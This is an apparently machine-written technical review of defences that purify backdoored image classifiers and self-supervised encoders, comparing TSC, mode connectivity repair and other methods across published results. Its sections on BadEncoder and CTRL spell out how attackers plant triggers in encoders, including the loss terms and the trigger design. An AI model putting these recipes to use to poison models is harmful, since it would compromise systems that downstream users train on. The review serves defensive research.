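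Accuracy stayed high along a trained quadratic curve between the two networks, but not along a straight line, even after alignment. Accuracy on images with misplaced boxes still changed along the curve, because one network relied on the box and the other did not. Repair by mode connectivity needs paths like this, where accuracy on ordinary data stays high while the network's use of a particular feature changes.

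The researchers also fine-tuned networks that relied on the box, using images without boxes for 100 epochs. With a small or medium learning rate, the new network usually had no barrier on the straight line to the old one and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the new network ignored the box. However, when the box had predicted the class perfectly during the original training, the network had learned nothing useful about the images, so fine-tuning had to change how it worked, even with a small learning rate.

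From these results, the paper conjectures that if a barrier remains between two networks after accounting for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features. It proves this only for a simplified model with one hidden layer.

The paper then uses the conjecture to design a repair called connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). CBFT trains on clean images while a second term in its loss creates a barrier between the new network and the old one. A third term makes the average features of each class similar with and without the box. The following accuracies are for networks originally trained with boxes on 60% of the images and then repaired with 2,500 images without boxes:

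| Test images | Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Usual box, different picture (scored by the box) | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The fine-tuned network was slightly more accurate on images without boxes, so a defender looking only at clean accuracy would prefer it. But when the box indicated a different class from the picture, the network usually predicted the class indicated by the box. CBFT worked less well on CIFAR-100. When the original training used boxes on 90% of the images, the network's accuracy after CBFT was 28.5% without the box and 72.9% with it, so it still relied heavily on the box.

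Like the box, a trigger is easy to learn and absent from the clean samples, so the fine-tuning results help to explain why MCR failed against SSBA when it used a fine-tuned copy as the other end of the path. The comparison is limited, though, because the box indicated the correct class for all ten classes and appeared in most of the training images, whereas the SSBA trigger pointed to one class and appeared in 5% of them.

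A defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't use CBFT, because its two extra terms require images that contain the cue. TSC creates a barrier without such images, by reordering the neurons of a copy. However, the conjecture rightly excludes barriers that come only from neuron order, because the reordered copy relies on exactly the same features as the original. Any difference in features must come from training the networks on the path between them. TSC also has no equivalent of CBFT's third term, which trains the network to ignore a specific feature. In the CBFT paper's ablations, that term and the barrier term were both important.

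### Distance as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation of why TSC works is that moving the weights far enough from the backdoored model removes the backdoor, while training on clean data preserves accuracy. If so, reordering neurons helps because it provides a distant endpoint, and the mismatch between features is incidental.

Several findings fit this explanation. Plain fine-tuning barely moves the weights and often leaves the backdoor working, which is why Zhu and colleagues designed FT-SAM. In the experiments with boxes, only a large learning rate reliably stopped networks from using the cue. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* describes another purification method, which explicitly pushes the weights away from their starting point while limiting the loss on clean data.

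But distance alone is not enough, as the unaligned copy shows. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $W'$ is the same matrix after reordering, then

$$\|W-W'\|^2=2\|W\|^2-2\langle W,W'\rangle$$

because reordering doesn't change the norm. The last term is twice the sum of the products of matching entries. When the reordered weights are roughly unrelated to the original ones, this term is small, and the distance is about 1.4 times the norm of the layer. The copy is therefore a long way from the original, yet its backdoor works perfectly.

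The noisy models also suggest that distance from the backdoored model alone doesn't explain the low ASR on the curve. Given how Zhao and colleagues scaled the noise, a typical noisy model is about as far from the backdoored model as the other end of the curve is. The MCR network at $t=0.1$ is much closer, unless the curve's bend is very far from the midpoint between its ends. Yet the CIFAR-10 VGG networks had an ASR of 1.1% on the curve and at least 91% with noise, although the noisy models may have assigned every input to the attacker's class.

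Neither the unaligned copy nor the noisy models were trained on clean data after the move, so they don't rule out an explanation that combines distance with clean training. That explanation predicts most of what Peng and colleagues observed. Their MCR curve stays close to a backdoored model throughout, whereas the middle of the curve to the unaligned copy is far from both ends.

A direct test would be to add noise to a backdoored model, train it on the same clean samples as TSC until its accuracy recovered, and compare it with the TSC-repaired model at the same distance from the original. If both had a similar attack success rate, distance and clean training would be enough to explain the result. If the backdoor survived only in the model with added noise, the symmetry explanation would be stronger.

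### The missing test of random permutations

In their ablations, Peng and colleagues vary the number of rounds, the network design and $t$. They don't test a random permutation in place of the one that makes the copy's features as dissimilar as possible.

A random permutation would probably move the weights almost as far, since on average it leaves only one neuron in place, even in a layer of 512. The main difference would be in the activations. If each neuron's activations have mean zero and variance one, the average squared difference between two neurons with correlation $r$ is $2(1-r)$. For random pairs whose correlations average about zero, this would be near 2. If the Hungarian algorithm found pairs with an average correlation of −0.3, for example, it would be 2.6.

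If random permutations removed backdoors as well as TSC's permutations do, making the features as dissimilar as possible would be unnecessary, and the ordering of the bounds in the theorem would explain little of TSC's success. Symmetry would still be useful for obtaining a distant network with full accuracy using little computation. If random permutations did clearly worse at a similar distance in weight space, the result would support Peng and colleagues' view that dissimilar features raise the poisoned loss, and the difference would be hard to explain by distance.

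A further run could move every neuron and put the most similar other neuron in its place. Comparing this run with the random and maximally unaligned copies would show whether the ASR falls steadily as the features become less similar. Each condition would need several runs, since two random permutations may give different results. The experiment would also be useful in practice, because a defender can draw a random permutation without any clean samples.

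## Controlled comparisons on labelled image classifiers

MCR reliably removed backdoors in its designers' 2020 experiments. In a 2025 retest, it failed against most attacks, while TSC met its designers' criterion for success in every setting they tried. However, MCR started from different models in the two studies, and TSC's lead over its closest competitor depends on how strict the criterion is.

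### MCR in 2020

Zhao and colleagues compared MCR with fine-tuning, pruning and training a new network from scratch. Fine-tuning removed the white-block backdoor from the CIFAR-10 VGG network about as well as MCR did, with an ASR of 1.5% using 2,500 clean images and 2.8% using 50. MCR was more accurate, with an ACC of 63% using 50 images, compared with 46% for fine-tuning.

In the other three combinations of dataset and network, fine-tuning left much more of the backdoor when clean images were scarce:

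| Dataset and network | Clean images | MCR, ACC / ASR | Fine-tuning, ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 74% / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | 87% / 0.6% | 85% / 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77% / 2.3% | 83% / 20% |
| SVHN, VGG | 2,500 | 95% / 2% | 93% / 11% |
| SVHN, VGG | 250 | 87% / 9% | 89% / 30% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% |
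| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% |

Pruning followed by retraining kept accuracy high but did little to stop the trigger from working. On the CIFAR-10 VGG network, the attack success rate (ASR) was 43% with 2,500 images and 82% with 50.

The comparison favoured MCR in two ways. MCR had two trained networks to work with, while fine-tuning started from one. Zhao and colleagues also reported MCR's results at different positions $t$ for different combinations, whereas fine-tuning has no $t$ to choose.

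Two tests varied the attack slightly. In the first, the attacker had poisoned 30% of the training data for one network and 10% for the other. In the second, the trigger changed each image's predicted class to the one after its true class, instead of sending every image to a single class. MCR worked in both tests, but the trigger was still a white block in the corner.

### The 2025 retest

Peng and colleagues ran MCR on one backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned copy of it. They trained the curve for 200 epochs on 5% of the training set and took the network at $t=0.4$. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, the largest number used in the 2020 experiments.

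At a 5% poisoning rate, MCR left an ASR of 99.01% for the Blended attack and 92.06% for SSBA. Of the twelve attacks at this rate, it brought the ASR below 15% only for the white-square attack.

The choice of $t=0.4$ is unlikely to explain the difference from the 2020 results, because most networks between $t=0.1$ and $t=0.9$ on the earlier curves resisted the trigger.

The choice of trigger explains some of the variation in how well mode connectivity repair (MCR) works. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, MCR failed only against triggers other than the white square. But on ImageNet100 it also failed against the white square, with an attack success rate above 99% at both poisoning rates.

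The starting models probably matter more. The closest match to the 2020 experiment is a test on VGG19, a slightly deeper VGG network, with a white square and 2,500 clean images. MCR left an ASR of 55.21%, compared with 1.1% in 2020. The poisoning rate was 5% instead of 10%, which may account for part of the gap. But the main difference is that the 2020 curve joined two separately trained networks.

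MCR's success in 2020 with one model and its fine-tuned copy doesn't contradict this, because fine-tuning had already disabled the trigger in the copy. A curve that ends at a repaired network almost certainly passes through other repaired networks. If light fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place, both ends of the curve have it.

These experiments don't fully separate the causes, because neither paper tests MCR with two independently trained models against Blended or SSBA. Such a test would show whether MCR needs a second model or is weak against these triggers. The result would matter most to defenders who can obtain two models, for example from different suppliers using the same network design.

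MCR's performance also depended heavily on the network design, so its result on one network is weak evidence for how it will do on another. Against LF, an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, MCR left an ASR of 97.32% on PreAct-ResNet18, 22.22% on Inception-v3 and 1.02% on VGG19. TSC left an ASR below 4% on all three.

In a few cases MCR made the backdoor stronger. On ImageNet100 at a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR of LC, a clean-label attack, rose from 32.97% to 76.75%. Clean accuracy (ACC) also rose slightly, so a defender who checked only that metric would have thought the repair had worked.

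### TSC against seven other methods

Peng and colleagues tested TSC, MCR and the six label-based methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Most poisoning rates were 10%, 5% and 1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 1% and 0.5% on ImageNet100.

Besides the attacks already described, the tests included WaNet, which warps the image, and Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger the attacker optimises on a separate model. They also included SAPA and two versions of SBL, which aim to make backdoors harder to remove.

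The researchers count a defence as successful if the ASR is below 15%. Their tables contain 36 combinations of attack and poisoning rate for CIFAR-10 and 22 for ImageNet100. The number of successes for each method is as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10, out of 36 | ImageNet100, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| TSC | 36 | 22 |
| SAU | 32 | 20 |
| ANP | 21 | 4 |
| FT-SAM | 21 | 6 |
| I-BAU | 20 | 9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 18 | 11 |
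| Fine-Pruning | 11 | 7 |
| MCR | 6 | 2 |

Each column includes one attack whose attack success rate was already below 15% without a defence. TSC also met the threshold in all 28 settings on GTSRB, and against eight attacks on VGG19 and eight on Inception-v3.

The methods differ more clearly on ImageNet100 than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet100 has larger images and ten times as many classes, and the poisoning rates were lower. ANP and FT-SAM succeeded in more than half of the CIFAR-10 settings but mostly failed on ImageNet100. Peng and colleagues didn't tune TSC's settings on this dataset.

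The successes hide differences in accuracy. The table below gives ACC and ASR for a selection of cases, including several in which FT-SAM or SAU did better than TSC:

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square, 1% | 93.14 / 74.73 | 92.39 / 1.57 | 65.38 / 2.06 | 90.71 / 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA, 1% | 93.43 / 73.44 | 93.02 / 1.49 | 91.38 / 0.99 | 91.18 / 2.18 |
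| CIFAR-10, Blended, 1% | 93.76 / 94.88 | 93.00 / 49.36 | 90.02 / 36.16 | 91.12 / 12.46 |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus, 5% | 93.72 / 90.91 | 93.19 / 27.92 | 90.72 / 1.57 | 91.35 / 14.48 |
| ImageNet100, WaNet, 0.5% | 83.34 / 53.92 | 83.90 / 0.12 | 76.18 / 0.18 | 80.70 / 0.28 |
| ImageNet100, Blended, 1% | 84.90 / 98.04 | 83.86 / 82.00 | 69.24 / 0.53 | 75.88 / 6.35 |
| ImageNet100, SBL-Blended, 1% | 72.68 / 99.17 | 83.92 / 92.69 | 76.78 / 39.29 | 77.16 / 8.87 |

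When FT-SAM works, it is the better choice, because it kept a higher ACC than TSC in all 21 of its successful CIFAR-10 settings. But a defender can't tell if it has worked, because ACC is about 93% whether the remaining ASR is 1% or 80%.

SAU is a closer competitor. On CIFAR-10, it had both a higher ACC and a lower ASR than TSC in 17 of the 36 settings, while TSC was better on both measures in five. On ImageNet100, however, TSC had the higher ACC in 21 of the 22 settings, and its average ACC over all 22 was 4.6 percentage points higher.

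SAU also sometimes fails badly. Its ACC against the white square on CIFAR-10 dropped to 65.38%, and on GTSRB it dropped to 10.30% in one setting and 6.32% in another. TSC's ACC on GTSRB never dropped below 97%. SAU's failures are large enough that a defender would notice them by testing the repaired model on labelled images, and could then run SAU again or use another method.

The GTSRB results for the other methods may be unreliable. I-BAU and SAU have the same published ACC and ASR to two decimal places in six rows, which suggests a copying error. One row also gives FT-SAM an ACC of zero. These problems don't affect the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 counts.

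### The 15% threshold

An ASR limit of 15% is lenient. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so the 12.46% ASR that remained after TSC for the Blended attack at a 1% poisoning rate means that more than 1,100 of them were still classified as the target class when the trigger was added. If the repaired network's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly across the classes, only about 1% of the 9,000 images would be classified that way.

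Nine of TSC's results across the three datasets lie between 10% and 15%. Six of them are for the Blended attack, and the others are for LF, SIG and Narcissus. With a stricter threshold, the ranking of the two best methods changes. These are their successes in the 58 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100:

| Threshold for success | TSC | SAU |
|---|---|---|
| ASR below 15% | 58 | 52 |
| ASR below 10% | 52 | 50 |
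| ASR below 5% | 35 | 46 |

TSC is more consistent, with a worst ASR of 14.48% compared with 39.29% for SAU. But SAU more often removes nearly all of the backdoor. An ASR of 10% may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success and can try many times, such as someone who submits ten versions of a banned image to get one past a filter.

Some of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor. The Blended trigger covers the whole image with a faint picture, which could cause even a network never trained on it to misclassify the image. Researchers could test this by counting how many triggered images an unpoisoned network assigns to the target class, but Peng and colleagues report only ACC for their unpoisoned networks.

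### The cost in clean accuracy

A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor may repair it unnecessarily. The most relevant cost is therefore the accuracy lost on a model that was clean to begin with:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.12% | 99.20% | 84.32% |
| Neural Cleanse | 93.12% | 99.20% | 84.32% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.10% | 99.11% | 82.22% |
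| FT-SAM | 91.32% | 98.04% | 82.90% |
| TSC | 91.12% | 98.31% | 81.44% |
| MCR | 90.98% | 98.14% | 81.46% |
| SAU | 89.97% | 96.84% | 76.93% |
| I-BAU | 87.47% | 95.40% | 77.10% |
| ANP | 83.09% | 95.43% | 77.78% |

On ImageNet100, TSC lowers accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every 35 images. On GTSRB, it more than doubles the error rate, from 0.80% to 1.69%. Peng and colleagues call the losses acceptable. That seems fair for a model from an untrusted source, but less so for a traffic-sign reader that probably has no backdoor.

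*TARE* recommends comparing a model's loss of accuracy after a defence with the loss in a matching model that was never poisoned. The second loss shows how much accuracy the procedure removes by itself. On ImageNet100, TSC reduced ACC by 4.1 points on the model with a white-square backdoor at a 0.5% poisoning rate, and by 9.0 points on the model with a Blended backdoor at 1%. The unpoisoned model lost 2.9 points, so removing the Blended backdoor may have damaged features that the network also used for ordinary images.

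On ImageNet100, MCR lowered the unpoisoned model's ACC from 84.32% to 81.46%, but raised ACC from 84.22% to 85.04% on the model attacked with LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate. This is strange because the attack had failed even without a defence, so the two models should have been almost the same. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, where MCR lowered ACC by 2.1 points on the unpoisoned model and by 0.1 points on the model with a Blended backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate.

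Peng and colleagues describe the settings as the same apart from the attack. Either some other setting differed or the results vary considerably between runs. In both cases, a difference of two or three points between methods in the table above is weak evidence that one is better.

### Limits of the experimental design

The tables have no error bars, so it is unclear how many of the smaller differences would appear again in a second run. Some results suggest considerable variation between runs. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 91.07% for the white-square version of SBL at a 10% poisoning rate, 1.13% at 5% and 31.77% at 1%. An effect of the poisoning rate would probably be more regular. TSC's advantage over MCR is too large and consistent to be chance, but its advantage over SAU might be chance.

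In all the classifier experiments, the defender had 5% of the training set. In the 2020 results, MCR lost 25 points of accuracy when the number of clean images fell from 2,500 to 50. The experiments don't show whether TSC would do better or worse than MCR with so few images. It could overfit more because it trains six curves on the same images, but it might lose less accuracy because each curve starts from a working network.

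The source of the clean images also matters. They came from the original training set, so the network had presumably seen most of them before, whereas Zhao and colleagues used images from the test set. A real defender would often have to collect new images, which may differ from the training images in lighting, camera or background. Neither paper tests such images on classifiers.

A low ASR doesn't mean that triggered images get the correct class, as SAU's results against BadNets showed. Zhao and colleagues checked this for MCR, but Peng and colleagues didn't report it for TSC. This omission matters because TSC worked in the two-neuron example partly by creating new errors on triggered inputs.

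All the attacks in the 2025 comparison sent triggered images to a single class. The 2020 attack that moves each image to the next class would be a useful addition. It would be harder for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single target class, but TSC makes no assumption about the target and might be unaffected.

The methods also trained for very different lengths of time. TSC's curves trained for 1,200 epochs on the clean samples, compared with 200 for MCR and 100 for FT-SAM. Longer training might have helped the other methods, or it might only have made them overfit. The most informative additional experiment would be to run MCR three times, starting each run from the network the previous one produced. If the backdoor survived, TSC's success would more likely be due to reordering the neurons than to extra training.

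The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible explanation. It started at 0.02 for TSC and 0.01 for FT-SAM, and larger steps can help remove a backdoor. But MCR also started at 0.02 and mostly failed, so the higher rate can't be enough by itself.

Two choices may have made the other methods look weaker than they are. Fine-Pruning removed only 1% of the network before fine-tuning it, although its designers intended pruning to continue until accuracy dropped too far. The comparison also leaves out feature shift tuning, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues. Peng and colleagues describe it as a promising way to make fine-tuning work at low poisoning rates, where FT-SAM performed worst.

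### Results from other research groups

The 2025 retest of MCR was independent, although the researchers who ran it were also proposing a replacement. All the TSC results above come from TSC's own designers.

Later comparisons don't necessarily include either method. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, compared their own method, LMR, with eight others on CIFAR-10. They left out both MCR and TSC, but they did test Fine-Pruning and I-BAU, so their results show how far the same defence can vary from one laboratory to another. These are the ASRs at a 10% poisoning rate:

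| Defence and attack | Peng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, Blended | 18.42% | 9.39% |
| Fine-Pruning, SIG | 0.69% | 8.21% |
| I-BAU, Blended | 9.52% | 17.23% |
| I-BAU, SIG | 3.61% | 38.66% |
| I-BAU, WaNet | 13.44% | 0.96% |

Differences in the amount of data may explain much of the variation. Yang and colleagues gave each defence 100 images, or 1% of the test set, while Peng and colleagues gave 2,500. Yang and colleagues also implanted each backdoor in a network that was already accurate. Whatever the cause, comparing the published results for TSC and LMR is not a reliable way to rank them.

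### Repairs that need less data

LMR uses few images, but it needs their class labels and a guess at the target class. To make this guess, it first trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images. When the copy's accuracy is close to chance, the class it favours most is usually the attacker's target, because this training disrupts the backdoor less than the ordinary features. Yang and colleagues report that this procedure identified the target class in every test.

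LMR then works on the scores that the network gives each class before choosing the highest. For a clean image from any class other than the suspected target, it adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; z_c-\max_{j\ne c} z_j+m\big)$$

to the loss, where $z_c$ is the score of the suspected class, the inner maximum is the highest score among the other classes, and $m$ is 3 in the experiments. The penalty is zero once the suspected class trails the leading class by at least 3. A trigger then has to raise the target's score much further to change the prediction. Finally, LMR prunes the connections into the last layer whose weights for the suspected class changed most, and fine-tunes the network so that it recognises that class again.

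With 100 images, LMR reduced the ASR of the white-patch, Blended and SIG attacks to below 0.5%, and ACC fell by no more than one percentage point. These results are better than TSC's, but the attacks all used a 10% poisoning rate, at which Peng and colleagues found backdoors easiest to remove. LMR also depends on the attack having one target class. If the trigger makes the model assign each image to the next class, there is no single score to lower.

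Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model, such as by rounding its weights to 8 bits. The original model ignores the trigger, so measuring its ASR would not reveal the backdoor. The classifier experiments with MCR and TSC did not include such backdoors. Both methods change weights throughout the network, which could disrupt a backdoor that depends on exact rounding, but this is a guess until someone compresses the repaired models and tests them.

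### Fusion and merging without clean data

Fusion combines the weights of two networks instead of training a curve between them. A 2020 method by Singh and Jaggi first aligns the neurons using optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items with the least total mismatch. The alignment is soft, so one neuron can correspond to a mixture of several others. A defender who aligns the networks by their weights can run the whole process without images.

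One possible repair is to prune the neurons most likely to carry the backdoor from a copy, then fuse the copy with the original to recover accuracy. The two-neuron network shows the difficulty. Its output weights are (1, −3), and removing the trigger unit changes them to (1, 0). A fused network that takes a share $w$ of its weights from the original has output weights $(1,-3w)$, so for the triggered input (1, 1) it gives

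$$1-3w$$

The correct answer requires an output above 0.5, so $w$ must be less than one sixth. An equal average gives −0.5, so the backdoor still works. In this example, the defender would do better to use the pruned copy alone. Fusion makes sense only if pruning has also removed useful neurons, but then the original network restores the backdoor along with the useful features.

Model merging averages a suspect model with others trained for the same or related tasks. The same arithmetic applies if the other models have no backdoor. With one backdoored model among $k$, the trigger unit's weight becomes $-3/k$, so restoring the correct answer would take at least seven models. Real networks may need fewer, because each layer can weaken the trigger's signal further, but adding models still weakens the backdoor only gradually.

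Merging does not remove a backdoor that all the models share, as they might if their makers fine-tuned them from the same poisoned base. Separately trained models are less likely to share a backdoor, but a defender has to align them or train a curve between them before combining them, and training the curve again requires clean samples.

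## Experiments on contrastive image encoders trained without labels

In a backdoored encoder, the trigger makes an image's features resemble those of the attacker's chosen class. Peng and colleagues tested repairs on SimCLR encoders in 14 settings. Without using class labels, TSC reduced the attack success rate to about 10% or less in all of them. SSL-Cleanse, which also needs no labels, did about as well. MCR met the 15% threshold in six settings.

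### How a backdoor in an encoder reaches a classifier

Suppose a user downloads an encoder and trains a classifier on its features, with trucks as one of the classes. The classifier learns which features trucks have. If the encoder gives truck-like features to any image with the trigger, the classifier will label a horse image with the trigger as a truck, even though the user trained it only on clean, correctly labelled images. The same will happen to anyone else who uses the encoder for a task that includes trucks.

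Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe an attacker who controls the encoder. The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$, a set of $n$ unlabelled images and a single photo $r$ of the target class, which can come from the internet. With default weights, the attacker trains a modified encoder $f'$ to minimise

$$-\frac1n\sum_x s\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)\;-\;s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_x s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

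where $s$ is cosine similarity and $x\oplus e$ is image $x$ with the trigger added. The first term gives triggered images the same features as the photo. The second keeps the photo's own features where they were, so that later classifiers still recognise it. The third does the same for clean images, which preserves accuracy.

The attack needs all three terms. In a test with trucks as the target, the full loss gave an ASR of 99.7%. Removing the second term lowered the ASR to 59%. Removing the third lowered the ASR to 9% and accuracy from 76% to 50%, because the classifier no longer labelled the photo as a truck.

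The choice of photo matters for the same reason. Two other truck photos gave ASRs of 11.6% and 0.2%, but using all three together restored the ASR to 99.2%. The attacker doesn't need the original training images either. With 10,000 photos of food as the unlabelled set, the ASR was between 85% and 98% on three tasks.

### Poisoning without labels

The CTRL attack, from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022), requires only the ability to add images to the training data, which is realistic when developers collect images from the web. The attacker, who has no labels to change, adds a trigger to photos of the target class and puts them among the training images.

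SimCLR then creates the backdoor by itself, because the two variants of a poisoned image, whose features it pulls together, both contain the target object and the trigger. Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model, in which the features of a poisoned image are a mixture $(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$ of those of the original image $x$ and those of the trigger, now called $r$. With a plus sign for the second variant, the similarity that SimCLR increases is

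$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)^{\top}f(r^+)+f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\big)$$

The last term trains the encoder to give the trigger and the target class similar features. Adding the trigger to any other image then moves that image's features towards the target class.

This works only if both variants keep the trigger, and random cropping often removes a small patch. With a patch in the bottom-right corner of 1% of the training images, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 10.5%, about what guessing would give. CTRL uses a faint repeating pattern that covers the whole image and changes only its colour channels, where people are less likely to notice it. At the same poisoning rate, its ASR was 85.3% on CIFAR-10 but 20.4% on ImageNet100.

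A trigger can also be too strong. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the pattern in both the poisoned and the test images, the ASR rose to 100% and then fell to zero. In the model, a very strong trigger dominates the features, so the image no longer resembles the target class. By contrast, the ASR of a backdoor in an ordinary classifier rose to about 100% and stayed there.

The overlap between trigger and target class makes CTRL harder to detect. SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in features, found 28% of images with the CTRL trigger at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, compared with 63% when the same kind of trigger was in a supervised model. Activation clustering failed to identify the target class even with labels.

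The overlap could also be a problem for purification, because a repair that separates the trigger from the target class might damage that class's features. Peng and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which would partly hide such damage.

### What changes in TSC

For a SimCLR encoder, the defender trains both curves with the SimCLR loss on batches of 256 clean images. Alignment still compares only activations, so no step uses class labels.

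SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a projection head, a small extra network that takes the encoder's features as input. Users of the encoder don't need this head, but if the developer has published only the encoder, the defender would have to train a new head before training a curve.

Peng and colleagues use $t=0.25$ and two rounds. The network they take from each curve is therefore a weighted average of the current encoder (56%), the bend (38%) and the other end (6%). This is closer to the current encoder than in the classifier experiments, where $t$ was 0.4.

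Repairing an encoder also takes less computation, relative to the original training, than repairing a classifier. TSC trains two curves in each of two rounds. Each curve takes 200 epochs on 5% of the data, so the four together process as many images as 40 epochs on the full training set. Jia and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 encoders for 1,000 epochs, so TSC processes about 4% as many images as the original training, compared with 60% for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

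The researchers used labels only to measure ACC and ASR, but they used those measurements to choose $t$ and the number of rounds. They chose both using a CIFAR-10 encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor, tested on STL10, a set of object photos in ten classes. The main results include the same combination, so TSC's figures for it are partly a result of tuning.

All the encoders in these experiments were ResNets trained with SimCLR. Li and colleagues also used CTRL to attack BYOL and SimSiam, two related methods that don't push non-matching images apart, and reached ASRs of 61.9% and 74.9% on CIFAR-10. TSC could in principle use the BYOL and SimSiam losses. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, would need a different loss. They are usually transformers, so the alignment step would also have to handle attention heads as well as neurons.

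### Results against BadEncoder

Peng and colleagues used publicly available encoders with BadEncoder backdoors, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each task had its own encoder and target class, which was "truck" for STL10, a priority road sign for GTSRB and the digit 1 for SVHN. For the ImageNet encoders, the defender had 5% of ImageNet100, or roughly 0.5% of the full ImageNet training set. These are the ACC and ASR of linear probes, in percent:

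| Encoder and task | No defence | TSC | SSL-Cleanse | MCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL10 | 76.74 / 99.65 | 71.11 / 4.44 | 70.51 / 2.44 | 74.93 / 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, GTSRB | 81.12 / 98.79 | 77.57 / 1.68 | 75.50 / 1.23 | 75.51 / 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 63.12 / 98.71 | 64.13 / 10.26 | 61.01 / 7.95 | 57.35 / 65.58 |
| ImageNet, STL10 | 94.93 / 98.99 | 86.99 / 3.11 | 88.72 / 1.69 | 90.20 / 2.08 |
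| ImageNet, GTSRB | 75.94 / 99.76 | 69.47 / 6.47 | 67.55 / 1.81 | 72.38 / 0.13 |
| ImageNet, SVHN | 72.64 / 99.21 | 66.44 / 3.64 | 67.96 / 8.00 | 71.27 / 34.15 |

MCR did much better on these encoders than on classifiers. It met the 15% threshold on both STL10 tasks and both GTSRB tasks. On the two that used ImageNet encoders, it had a higher ACC and a lower ASR than TSC, so reordering the neurons brought no benefit there.

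This may be because BadEncoder creates its backdoor by fine-tuning a clean encoder, so a defender who fine-tunes it again on clean images may undo the change. If so, the fine-tuned copy at one end of MCR's curve may already be free of the backdoor. The experiments don't compare MCR with plain fine-tuning using the SimCLR loss on the same images. If plain fine-tuning worked as well as MCR, a defender might not need the curve against this attack.

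The SVHN results are harder to interpret because a white square often led to the target class even when the encoder had no backdoor. Jia and colleagues measured this rate at 37.5% with a CIFAR-10 encoder and 46.1% with one trained on STL10. They attribute this to the digit 1 being the most common class in SVHN. For the other tasks, the rate was at most 12.3%.

MCR's ASR of 65.58% on the CIFAR-10 encoder is well above these baselines, so some of the backdoor probably remained. Its 34.15% on the ImageNet encoder counts as a failure under the 15% threshold, but could be normal for an encoder that never had a backdoor. TSC and SSL-Cleanse had much lower rates than the baselines, perhaps because the two groups built their classifiers differently. Peng and colleagues could settle this by reporting the ASR for their own clean encoders.

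SVHN accuracy is also a poor measure of small differences between encoders. When Jia and colleagues added a backdoor to a CIFAR-10 encoder for this task, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 69.3%. TSC's one-point gain on the same task is therefore not evidence that TSC improves encoders.

### The accuracy cost for encoders

Against BadEncoder, TSC reduced accuracy most on STL10 with the ImageNet encoder, where ACC fell from 94.93% to 86.99%. The error rate rose to about two and a half times its original level, from 5.1% to 13.0%.

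Most of this loss occurs even when there is no backdoor to remove. On an unpoisoned encoder, TSC lowered accuracy on the same task from 95.62% to 89.81%. Across the six combinations of encoder and task, accuracy on unpoisoned encoders fell by an average of 5.0 percentage points with TSC, 5.6 with SSL-Cleanse and 4.0 with MCR. On unpoisoned classifiers, TSC lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

One possible cause is that the clean images didn't cover all the kinds of images the encoder would later be used on. They contained no close-ups of house numbers, for example, so nothing in the repair protected the features that distinguish digits. With a classifier, the clean images come from the task the defender wants to preserve.

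### Results against CTRL

For CTRL, Peng and colleagues trained the backdoored encoders themselves. They tested them with linear probes on other datasets, and on the original dataset with nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an image the most common label among the images with the most similar features. The figures are again ACC and ASR in percent:

| Encoder and task | No defence | TSC | SSL-Cleanse | MCR |
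|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same dataset | 84.66 / 93.84 | 82.25 / 3.95 | 80.05 / 2.95 | 81.45 / 44.64 |
| CIFAR-10, STL10 | 74.69 / 25.60 | 71.29 / 2.45 | 70.55 / 1.28 | 70.48 / 13.72 |
| CIFAR-10, GTSRB | 72.65 / 41.80 | 70.95 / 4.25 | 69.55 / 4.16 | 71.05 / 24.54 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 60.42 / 62.64 | 58.91 / 7.42 | 59.22 / 0.24 | 57.35 / 32.58 |
| ImageNet100, same dataset | 43.66 / 42.53 | 41.80 / 0.24 | 41.20 / 1.86 | 42.39 / 34.24 |
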